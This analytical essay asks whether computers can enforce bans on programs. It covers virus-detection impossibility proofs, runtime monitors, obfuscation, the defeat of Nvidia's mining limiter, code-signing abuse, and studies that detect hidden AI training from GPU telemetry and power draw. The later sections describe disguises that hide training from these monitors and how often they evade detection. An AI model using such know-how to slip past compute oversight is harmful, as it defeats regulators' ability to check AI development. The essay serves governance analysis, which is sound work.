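Hugo Tunius, a software developer, agrees that people should be able to run any code on hardware they own. But in *What Every Argument About Sideloading Gets Wrong*, he argues that Google's limits on Android apps restrict only what people do with Google's software, not what they do with the phone. On this view, a vendor may lock its operating system as long as owners are free to install a different one. That would protect owners from the vendor, but it would also let them easily get around any ban.

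Doctorow later lost faith in the chips, writing in *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby* (2024) that they "don't belong in your devices". He had seen manufacturers use similar controls to reject other companies' printer ink and repairs. He also worried about flaws in start-up software, since malware that gets in there can hide from every program that loads later. He argued that US law makes this worse because researchers who publish a way around the protection can face prison. He preferred a gadget designed by Edward Snowden and the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, which connects to a phone's circuits and shows what the phone is transmitting, so the owner does not have to trust the phone's own reports.

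In 2012 he had been less sure about machines that could kill many people. He opposed a rule that self-driving cars may run only government-approved software, because determined attackers would break the lock and a safe car has to cope with other cars that drive dangerously anyway. He found aircraft and nuclear power stations "much trickier". He still feared that letting regulators control the keys would encourage them to do the same elsewhere, but he thought one more rule might not spread to ordinary life because those industries already accept surprise inspections and constant reporting.

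His hesitation is reasonable, because most of the usual objections to an allowlist are weak for a nuclear power station. The operator doesn't need to run hobby programs on the reactor's control system and can wait months for approval of an update. Inspectors can also visit the few sites and check what is installed, which they could not do for every PC.

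## Whether a computer can recognise a forbidden program

A scanner that enforces a ban has to recognise every program that does the forbidden thing, however its author wrote it. Computer scientists have proved that no scanner can sort every program correctly by what it does. Good scanners still stop more than 99% of common malware in tests.

### Cohen's proof

Fred Cohen proved this for computer viruses while he was a graduate student at the University of Southern California. He defined a virus as a program that can alter other programs so that they contain a copy of it, possibly a changed one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, starts by supposing that someone has a perfect detector. It can examine any program, it always finishes, and its verdict of "virus" or "not a virus" is never wrong. Cohen then describes a program that works like this:

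1. It runs the detector on its own text.
2. If the verdict is "virus", it exits.
3. If the verdict is "not a virus", it infects another program.

If the detector calls the program a virus, the program never infects anything, so the verdict is a false positive. If the detector says it is not a virus, the program infects something, and the verdict is a false negative. A detector that never reaches a verdict has also failed, so no detector can be perfect.

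The detector's maker could add this program to a list of exceptions, but that would create a different detector, and someone could write another program that runs the new detector. Better engineering doesn't help, because the proof depends only on the detector's verdicts.

Running a suspicious program and watching it doesn't help either. A program may infect others only when it receives a particular input, so one harmless run is little evidence that the next will be harmless. Cohen's example is a compiler, which meets his definition of a virus when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself. A detector would have to predict which inputs will cause an infection by reading them, and Cohen had just shown that no detector can do this perfectly.

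3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post by Juan Tapiador, points out that Cohen defined viruses by how they spread, whatever else they do. Even a perfect virus detector would therefore not have been a perfect detector of harm, since some viruses could be useful. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) described one that would ask the user's permission and then compress the programs it infected, which could save over half the space they took up.

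### Rice's theorem

Cohen's argument also works for other behaviour. If step 3 is "print the plans for a gun", the argument shows that nobody can build a perfect detector of programs that print those plans. Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem, in his 1951 doctoral thesis. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide correctly, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

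The proof relies on the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that print a banned design, and wanted to know whether program A would stop on a certain input. They could write program B, which runs A on that input, hides A's output, and then prints the banned design. B prints the design only if A stops, so running the detector on B would show whether A stops. Since no program can do that in every case, the detector cannot exist. The same argument applies to any other forbidden behaviour.

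For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and, if it finds one, print the design. Someone would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program would break the ban.

These proofs assume unlimited memory. A program with limited memory and no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. A detector could in principle follow the program until one of these happened. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this method is impractical for real programs.

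### Viruses that are already known

Antivirus companies mostly look for malware they have already studied, which seems much easier. Cohen thought that a suitable scanner could catch any particular virus, though no single scanner could catch them all. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) presents an exception, a virus that no program can detect without error, even if the program's author has a sample of the virus and understands it completely.

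Cohen had shown that for every detector there is a virus it gets wrong, and Chess and White later showed that one virus can defeat every detector. Their virus has a slot that can hold any program. Each copy runs the program in its slot on the copy's own text and exits if the result is "true". Otherwise, it puts a randomly chosen program in the slot and spreads. The slot can therefore hold any detector written for this virus. A copy with that detector in its slot would exit if the detector identified it as the virus and spread if the detector did not, so the detector would be wrong about that copy either way.

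Chess and White did not think this mattered much in practice. A scanner could flag every program with the same overall structure, whatever was in the slot. It would wrongly flag some programs that exit without spreading, but no user would object, because nobody has a legitimate use for them. Chess and White suggested that a scanner is good enough if it catches every working copy of a virus and flags only a tiny number of the innocent programs that people actually have.

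Diomidis Spinellis (2003) proved that reliably identifying viruses of limited length is NP-complete. NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check, but computer scientists believe no method can find the solutions quickly in every case. One such problem is deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Spinellis designed a virus that works through this problem as it spreads. Each copy contains the formula, a mark that starts as "false", and a counter that selects a combination of values to try. The counter goes up by one with each copy. If the formula comes out true, the next copy and all later ones are marked "true". The formula "(x or y) and not x" has four combinations, and only "x false, y true" works, so the mark is "true" after four rounds of copying. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. If no combination works,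 the virus never produces a copy marked "true". A scanner that could always tell quickly whether a file marked "true" was a genuine descendant of the virus could therefore also solve the formula problem quickly.

Here too, a scanner can avoid the difficulty by accepting a few false positives. It can flag any file that contains the virus's copying code and ignore the mark and the counter. This check takes time proportional to the length of the file.

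Spinellis was less confident that this would keep working. Some viruses rewrite most of their code each time they spread, so scanners have only short patterns to look for, and short patterns also occur by chance. Spinellis estimated that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files would probably contain any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and 18 billion places on the disk where one could start, so each would appear about four times on average. An owner who wants to run a banned program can exploit this by changing the program until any pattern that still matches it also matches many unrelated files.

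### What a monitor can stop

A monitor follows a program as it runs and stops it just before it breaks a rule. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do on every input, so it can enforce some rules that a scanner cannot check in advance.

Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. Each must require that something bad never happens, and a violation must be visible from what the program has done so far. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message.

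A monitor cannot enforce a rule that a paying customer must eventually receive the service, because the service might still arrive later. It also cannot exactly enforce a rule that a program must not leak a secret. Whether the program's output reveals the secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

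The monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can forbid logins for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it can refuse each login, but it cannot guarantee that a system will answer every request within three minutes, because it cannot stop time from passing.

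*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks made before a program starts. The table shows some of the paper's examples.

| Rule | Can a check before launch decide it for every program? | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector, which holds start-up code | No | Yes |
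| The program eventually stops | No | No |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No |

A computer can enforce the last rule without anyone having to decide whether a program would react to the secret file. Before the program runs, the computer alters it so that any list of files it requests leaves out the secret one. A program that would have ignored the file works as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can.

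Monitors usually slow programs down, and they may stop a job partway through, leaving someone to undo what was done. Schneider assumes that a program cannot alter its monitor. But an owner who controls the kernel can alter the monitor, so a monitor imposed on an unwilling owner still needs an allowlist of low-level software.

A bigger problem for bans is that many forbidden activities consist entirely of steps that are allowed on their own. A monitor can stop a program from opening the camera because the program must request access from the operating system. But a program that designs a gun part does arithmetic and saves a file, as does one that designs a door hinge. A monitor that recorded only those actions would provide no basis for blocking either program.

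### Programs that nobody can read

People can also obfuscate a program, which means rewriting it to make it hard to understand. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defines an obfuscator as a tool that turns a program into another that does the same thing but is "unreadable" in some sense. Software companies could use one to protect their code from competitors, and malware writers could use one to hide malware from scanners.

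The strongest kind of obfuscation would make a program's code no more informative than running it. Barak and colleagues proved that no tool can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs for which anyone with any version of the code can work out a fact that running the program would not efficiently reveal. This does not help scanners much, because the programs are contrived and the result leaves open whether a tool could hide a particular banned program.

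Researchers then turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Many of the assumptions behind early attempts turned out to be false. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve this kind of obfuscation if four established assumptions about hard mathematical problems are true. A later survey by Jain and colleagues describes a construction that needs only three.

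With such a tool, someone could in principle write a calculator that does something forbidden when the user types a long secret password. A scanner without the password could not find the forbidden part by analysing the code, and would have almost no chance of triggering it in a test. Ordinary malware writers don't need anything this advanced, since compressing or encrypting a program already hides it from many scanners.

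A scanner could block every program it cannot read, but this would also block legitimate software that its makers have obfuscated. Obfuscation is less useful against a monitor, because even an unreadable version of the calculator has to go through the operating system to open a file or use the network.

### Rules that a computer can check

These limits apply to a detector that has to judge the behaviour of every possible program without error. A list keeper can avoid them by accepting some errors or by choosing a different rule.

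One option is to refuse every program that might break the rule. Suppose programs may not write to the first 512 positions on a disk, numbered 0 to 511. A scanner could accept a program only if each of its write instructions gives a fixed position of 512 or higher. It would refuse a program that calculates where to write as it runs, even if the result is always above 511. If programs cannot change their own instructions after the check, this scanner never accepts one that breaks the rule. But ordinary software constantly calculates where to write, so the scanner would refuse much of it.

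A list keeper can also ban programs that contain a particular piece of text. Cohen's sample virus put the line "1234567" at the start of each program it infected, so that it would not infect the same program twice. He wrote a replacement for the computer's "run" command that refused any file beginning with that line. It could decide every case correctly because it only had to compare text. Cohen then pointed out that an attacker could change the line to "123456", and the new command would miss the virus even though it still applied its rule correctly.

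A limit on resources is harder to evade by rewording the program. For example, an operating system can hold every program to 8 gigabytes of memory by refusing to supply more. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because two programs can produce the same results while using different amounts of memory. However, the limit also applies to harmless programs, and owners can sometimes work around it. Someone with a 20-gigabyte job might be able to divide it into three parts, run them one after another and save the results of each to disk.

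Time limits are similar. To check in advance that a program always stops within 100 steps, Hamlen and colleagues would run the program on every possible input of 100 symbols, since it cannot read more than that in 100 steps. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are about 1.3 million trillion trillion inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A monitor only has to count the steps as the program runs and stop it if it is still running after 100.

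A time limit can also defeat Cohen's contradictory program. If the detector needs 1,000 steps to reach a verdict and programs may run for only 100, the program will run out of time before it has a verdict to contradict. This works only if the limit is shorter than the scan, so it doesn't help on an ordinary computer, where people leave programs running for days.

Malware sometimes has to recognise programs too, so the same limits can protect its victims. Cohen discusses a compiler designed by Ken Thompson that recognises when someone is compiling the login program and inserts a secret way in. Cohen's defence was to write a login program so different from the original that the compiler could not tell in the time available that the two programs did the same job. He added that anyone who knew exactly how the compiler recognised the login program could probably avoid detection easily.

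### Making the supplier prove that a program is safe

The scanner that checked disk positions refused many harmless programs because it could not determine what they would do, though the people who wrote them often could. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated rule. The computer checks the proof before running the program, and refuses to run it if the proof is missing or wrong. Schneider notes that a program that passes this check needs no monitor to enforce that rule.

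Suppose a program calculates each disk position by adding 512 to a number that is never negative. The supplier would prove that the number cannot be below zero whenever the program writes to the disk. Each position is then at least 512, so the program cannot write to the forbidden positions below that. The computer only has to check that each step of the supplier's proof follows from the ones before it. If the supplier cannot find a proof, they can add an instruction that stops the program whenever the position is below 512, and prove that every write comes after this test.

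Proof-carrying code does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the computer refuses every program that lacks a valid proof, including some safe ones. It is therefore a form of allowlisting. The list keeper publishes a rule instead of a list of names, and any program with a valid proof is allowed automatically. This removes much of what people dislike about the lists that Apple and Google keep. A hobbyist would not have to pay a fee, show an ID or wait for a reviewer, and a government could not get one app removed without changing the rule for everyone. But any older program without a proof would stop working until someone wrote a proof for it.

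Suppliers originally had to write the proofs by hand. Later, compilers could produce them automatically for certain rules, if the programmer used a language designed to prevent errors such as writing to the wrong part of memory. AI models can now write long proofs that a computer can check, which should make the method practical for more programs and more rules. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker will reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but the owner does have to trust the checker. A ban would also have to stop the owner from replacing the checker.

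A valid proof can still give false confidence if the rule is badly written. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, and some of these may be hidden deep in the system. An AI model could help find them. For many bans, though, people would first have to agree on a mathematical definition of the forbidden behaviour. The rule "never writes to positions 0 to 511" is precise enough to prove, but "never helps anyone to make a gun" is not, because the same program could design a gun barrel or a water pipe, depending on what the user intends.

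## Attempts to detect one kind of computation on a general-purpose chip

Ethereum mining is much easier to define than helping someone make a gun, because all miners had to use the same published calculation. Until 2022, they earned this cryptocurrency by racing to find numbers that produced a hash below a set target. Most used graphics cards, whose main chip, the GPU (graphics processing unit), does thousands of simple calculations at once. Miners bought up cards when they were already scarce, and Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, wanted more of them to reach gamers. It tried to make a card that would run everything at full speed except Ethereum mining.

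### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia announced its limiter in February 2021, shortly before it began selling the RTX 3060 card. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining calculation and cut its speed by about half. The limiter was in effect a blocklist with one entry, although it slowed the computation instead of stopping it. Nvidia also launched separate cards for professional miners, which had no display outputs.

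Miners immediately wondered whether they could avoid the limiter by installing a different driver. An Nvidia spokesman replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in start-up software (its BIOS) prevented anyone from removing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia*.

Less than a month after the launch, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter when it gave developers and Windows testers a trial driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

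There had been earlier reports of miners defeating the limiter, but some of those miners were mining a different cryptocurrency, according to *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021). This suggests that the limiter affected only the calculation Nvidia had named, and that owners could avoid it by mining another coin if they were willing to accept what it paid.

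Nvidia then made RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 incompatible with the faulty driver and all older ones. Cards already sold could still run the faulty driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, thought Nvidia had probably blown tiny fuses in the new chips, permanently preventing them from accepting old versions of the BIOS. The new BIOS would reject old drivers, and the new driver would limit mining. If Smith was right, the one-entry blocklist depended on an allowlist of low-level software. Any scanner depends on such an allowlist if the computer's owner wants to remove the scanner.

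In late May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* explained that the new boxes carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, because Nvidia had already sold unrestricted versions of these cards.

### How miners got around it

By about August 2021, the mining company NiceHash had written software that recovered 70% of a limited card's full speed, according to KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. Another program used the remaining 30% of the card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

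On 7 May 2022 NiceHash announced that it had recovered the full speed on most cards, but did not explain how. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million hashes a second to between 108 and 110 million. On 19 May NiceHash released software that restored 90% of full speed on two models with a newer version of the limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

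The miners had two advantages that a government should expect its opponents to have too. First, the limiter was on their own computers, so they could test a change within minutes. Second, only one team had to succeed. Tom's Hardware estimated that an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day, so a card limited to 70% of its full mining speed lost its owner roughly a dollar a day. Few people would spend months on reverse engineering to recover a dollar a day, but across 100,000 cards the loss is $100,000 a day. A mining company can attract customers by recovering that income for them.

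Still, the limiter partly worked. More than 14 months passed between the launch of the RTX 3060 and the full unlock. By then card prices were falling, and Ethereum mining was about to end, in September 2022. Nvidia only needed to make its cards less attractive to miners for a year or so. A ban on a dangerous computation might have to last much longer, and slowing the computation by 30% or 50% would not be enough.

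### Telling training from inference

Many proposals for regulating AI would restrict the training of large models but allow inference, the use of a finished model, for example to answer questions. An inspector would then have to distinguish training from inference on chips that can do either.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In inference, the chip passes data forward through the model to get a result. Training also starts with this forward pass, but the chip then works backward through the model to find out how each number in it should change, and updates those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. A model can't be trained without this extra work.

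Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings about once a second, which does not slow the chip down or reveal anything about the model or its data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 were jobs such as video rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

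Measuring how hard the chip was working was not enough to identify training, because 101 of the 286 kinds of non-training AI work the researchers tried had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training. They therefore built a classifier that also uses patterns over time, such as regular rises and falls in power. It has 400 decision trees, each of which votes on whether the last 30 seconds of readings came from training.

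The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. The researchers also tested it on each of nine GPU models after building it with data from only the other eight. It made no mistakes on eight of the models and very few on the remaining one.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to make training look like something else and added examples of these disguises to the classifier's data. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

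A real evader would use a disguise that the inspector had never seen. To imitate this, the researchers repeatedly trained the classifier without one family of disguises, then tested it on that family. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises made without inside knowledge of the classifier. Its lowest accuracy was 42.6%, on a disguise made by someone who had studied how an earlier version worked. Before the researchers updated the classifier, evaders with this knowledge had escaped detection up to 94% of the time.

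Rahman and Tajdari compare that situation to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier, and call it a "disaster scenario". Miners had the limiter from the start, because it came with every limited card. A regulator could keep its classifier on its own servers, as antivirus companies do with some of their detection rules. That would slow evaders down, but they could still learn a lot by building a similar classifier and practising against it.

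Training that used several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, whichever disguise the researchers left out. GPUs that train a model together must keep exchanging data, which gives the classifier another pattern to detect. This result is encouraging because training the largest models takes thousands of GPUs, but the researchers never used more than eight at once.

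### Readings that the operator cannot forge

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company is checking on a customer, because the company controls the computer that collects the readings, but not when a regulator is checking on the cloud company. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), anyone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's readings, and even an advanced chip such as Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-evident log of its use. An operator could therefore train a model without disguising the computation and send the regulator readings from a lawful job.

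Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say a regulator would need hardware that protects the readings on the chip, signs them before sending them, and checks the monitoring software as it starts. No current GPU offers all of this. Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid relying on trusted readings by sending a GPU puzzles and timing its answers. A busy chip takes longer to answer, so the method can roughly indicate how much other work the chip is doing, but it can't show whether that work is training.

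An inspector could also measure the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 to measure the current. The inspector would own the coil, so the operator could change the measurements only by changing what the chip did or by tampering with the coil.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, including training and inference with 17 language models. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. Always answering "training" would have been right about 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's power draw when it updated the model.

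The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its data. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the hardest one, they estimated a detection rate between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in power raised that rate to at least 98%.

The 98% figure comes from a rule the researchers wrote after they had found out which disguise was causing trouble. It shows that an inspector who knows about a disguise can often find a way to detect it, as Rahman and Tajdari also found, but it is weak evidence about how well an inspector would detect a new one. The researchers had also tuned the rule to raise no extra false alarms on their own recordings, and it did raise some on recordings they had not used for tuning.

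### What it costs to hide

A miner who installed NiceHash's software in May 2022 restored the card's full speed, whereas hiding AI training slows it down. The four disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's study reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, estimated how much extra computation it would take to hide training from a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. GPUs that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in time with them. The researchers simulated this rhythm and eight ways of concealing it. Only one of the eight hid a large share of the training from their detector. In experiments with a small model, that method needed 93% to 267% more computation to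 train the model equally well.

If the same percentages applied to large models, hiding a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million would add between $93 million and $267 million to its cost. A company whose competitors train openly might decide that hiding was not worth it, but a government that believed the model was vital to its security might well pay. The cost of evasion is therefore a better deterrent in domestic regulation than in a treaty between rivals.

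A power meter is less useful for finding out how much hidden computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone limit the amount only weakly.

### False alarms when hidden training is rare

A detector that is right 98.2% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 lawful jobs, none of which is training, and 10 hidden training runs. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is run once on each job, it would wrongly flag 3.06% of the lawful jobs, or 306, and correctly flag 98.9% of the hidden runs, or nearly all 10. Only about one alarm in 32 would be a hidden training run.

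The table shows how the numbers change if all the hidden runs use the disguise that is hardest to detect, or if some of the lawful jobs are permitted training runs.

| 10,000 lawful jobs and 10 hidden training runs | Lawful jobs flagged | Hidden runs flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawful job is training | 306 | About 10 | 1 in 32 |
| The same, but all hidden runs use the hardest disguise | 306 | About 4 | 1 in 73 |
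| 1,000 of the lawful jobs are permitted training | 1,264 | About 10 | 1 in 129 |

In the last row, the classifier correctly labels 989 of the permitted training runs as training. It cannot distinguish them from forbidden runs, because the two may differ only in size or in who is running them.

These sums are simplified because the 3.06% false-alarm rate applies to 30-second samples, not whole jobs. If each of the 120 samples in an hour-long job had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, about 98% of lawful hour-long jobs would set off at least one. In practice the errors probably cluster in jobs that resemble training, so fewer jobs would set off false alarms, but each of those jobs would set off many. A company could reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for flagging a job, but the classifier would then miss more hidden training.

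Combining many samples before raising an alarm makes more sense. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from five-minute samples over a whole day. They aimed for false alarms on only 0.1% of lawful days, and got three in 2,000. Even against the most effective disguise they found, the detector caught 87% of training runs within a day. At that detection rate and the target false alarm rate, 10,000 lawful days and 10 hidden runs would produce about 10 false alarms and 9 genuine ones, few enough to investigate.

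The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real data centre. Watching a job for longer removes only random errors. Some lawful work, including some large batches of inference, has a rhythm like that of training, and the longer an inspector watches it, the more likely a false alarm becomes.

### Checking that a chip does only what its operator declared

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) replaces the blocklist with an allowlist. The operator states in advance what a GPU will run, the inspector records the current the GPU draws while running it, and the detector flags anything different. The detector needs no examples of training or disguised training, and lawful work that looks like training is less of a problem if the inspector has already recorded it.

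Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 with a small language model. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained hidden training, for each of the five disguises Kimpson tried. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

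That false alarm rate is less certain than it seems, because the GPU was idle for more than eight of the 8.8 hours and spent only about half an hour writing answers. The monitor raised no false alarms in that half hour, but with so little data, the true rate while writing answers could be as high as six an hour. Kimpson did not measure false alarms on new recordings of prompt reading.

The method also has the usual drawbacks of an allowlist. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly when the GPU did harmless but undeclared work. The recordings can also go out of date. When Kimpson used a short recording from one day as the reference, the monitor flagged 29% of samples of the same kind of work from other days. An inspector would have to record each kind of work on several days, and a busy AI service might run many kinds.

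Sedgewick and colleagues warned that an allowlist made on an infected computer will include the malware. Similarly, if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the reference recording, the detector may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm. An inspector can check for this by running some known training and making sure the alarm goes off. But Kimpson found that a detector can pass this test and still miss better-hidden training, so the inspector needs to control the GPU while making the recording.

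Kimpson also tested two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. Kimpson's recordings came from the same model of GPU and the same kind of probe, but they had far fewer measurements per second and covered different workloads. One detector classed every sample of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A regulator therefore could not assume that a detector with 97% accuracy in one laboratory would work elsewhere.

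### Conditions nobody has tested

The largest AI models train on thousands of chips in many connected machines, but Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each measured a single GPU, and Rahman and Tajdari used one machine at a time. All of them used Nvidia hardware, so none tested Google's or Huawei's AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test disguises that rewrite the GPU's low-level code, or recordings from a service with many users at once.

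In each study, the same people designed the disguises and the detector. They had good reason to be thorough, but they did not stand to make money by getting past the detector. NiceHash did stand to make money by defeating a limiter that Nvidia launched in February 2021, and it took until May 2022 to do so. Nobody has yet given a well-funded team a year and a strong incentive to beat one of the AI detectors. Rahman and Tajdari have published their code and invited others to try.

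A detector of training could also become less useful even if nobody evades it. AI companies increasingly improve a model's results by letting it do more computation while it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, and that the two may become harder to tell apart by their effects on a chip. A model that kept learning from its users while answering them would be doing training and inference at once.

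## Whether a list of approved programs stays closed

An allowlist does not have to recognise forbidden programs, so attackers try to get malware approved or to keep using a program after its approval should have ended. They can also give harmful instructions to a program already on the list.

### Malware with a valid signature

In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras looked for malware with valid Windows signatures. They started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus products had flagged on customers' computers, of which about 1.05 million had some kind of signature. They removed adware and other unwanted programs, and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products classified as malicious. This left 325 pieces of malware, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. The rest had signatures that were damaged or did not match the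 file.

To work out how attackers had obtained each certificate, the researchers checked what else it had signed. If it had also signed harmless programs, somebody had probably stolen the key from an honest developer. If it had signed only malware, a certificate authority had probably issued it to the attacker.

| How the malware probably got its signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Someone stole a legitimate developer's key | 72 |
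| An authority issued the certificate to someone using another company's or person's identity | 22 |
| An authority issued the certificate to a shell company | 5 |
| A developer unknowingly signed an infected program | 3 |
| Unclear | 9 |

The researchers emailed 23 publishers whose keys seemed to have leaked. All eight who replied confirmed that the certificates were theirs, and five had not known about the malware. Two insisted that the antivirus products were wrong about the files, but the researchers checked and disagreed.

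The total of 189 is a minimum, because the researchers chose a strict test so they could examine every file by hand. When they required only five antivirus products to agree, they found 1,136.

The three certificates in the fourth row are the most worrying for anyone who keeps an allowlist. Malware called Induc had infected the compilers on programmers' computers, so the programmers signed programs that already contained it. Induc was on about 93,000 computers, 180 of which had the compiler. Stricter rules about who may have a certificate would not have helped, since the signers were honest. An administrator who approved each new version by its hash would probably have approved the infected versions too.

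Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier study on a much larger scale in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. They found 228,206 pieces of malware signed under 11,797 certificates from public authorities. Their headline figure of 3.2 million files also includes unwanted programs and invalid signatures. They counted a file if as few as three antivirus products flagged it, so comparing the two studies does not show how fast the problem has grown. Within their data, though, files signed with stolen or fraudulently obtained certificates were about four times as common in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years.

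The certificates came from 46 authorities and named holders in 114 countries. Authorities often check an applicant against local company records, which are less reliable in some countries than in others. Since Windows accepts a certificate from any trusted authority, an attacker only needs to fool the most careless one.

Since 2017, industry rules have begun to require developers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, where they are harder to steal. But Zhao and colleagues found a noticeable rise in certificates that attackers got by applying under a stolen or invented identity.

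### A signing service for criminals

The same study found unusually little malware signed under Microsoft's own certificates, and suggested that Microsoft might be very good at preventing abuse. The study's samples ended in October 2024. From May 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest obtained more than a thousand certificates from Microsoft's Artifact Signing service, according to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026). The service checks applicants' identities, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed these checks using stolen identities from the United States and Canada.

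Fox Tempest signed other criminals' malware for $5,000 to $9,000 and did not attack anyone directly. Its customers included ransomware gangs, who disguised their malware as familiar programs such as Microsoft Teams.

Microsoft revoked the certificates, and in May 2026 it seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft reports in *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) that it has also strengthened its identity checks. The criminals had already tried to move to another signing service, and Microsoft expects them to rebuild. It argues that persisting is worthwhile because each disruption makes attacks slower, riskier and more expensive.

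The prices support this argument. Nobody would pay $5,000 for a signature if unsigned malware worked just as well, so the signature check must be stopping some attacks. But Microsoft links the group to ransomware gangs that have made millions, and those gangs can afford the fee.

These cases involve a very loose allowlist. Windows normally lets people run unsigned programs after a warning, and a signature from any trusted authority makes a program look more trustworthy. An office that approves only named products from 30 publishers would block a program signed by an unfamiliar company, even if its certificate were genuine.

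### Malware that Apple notarized

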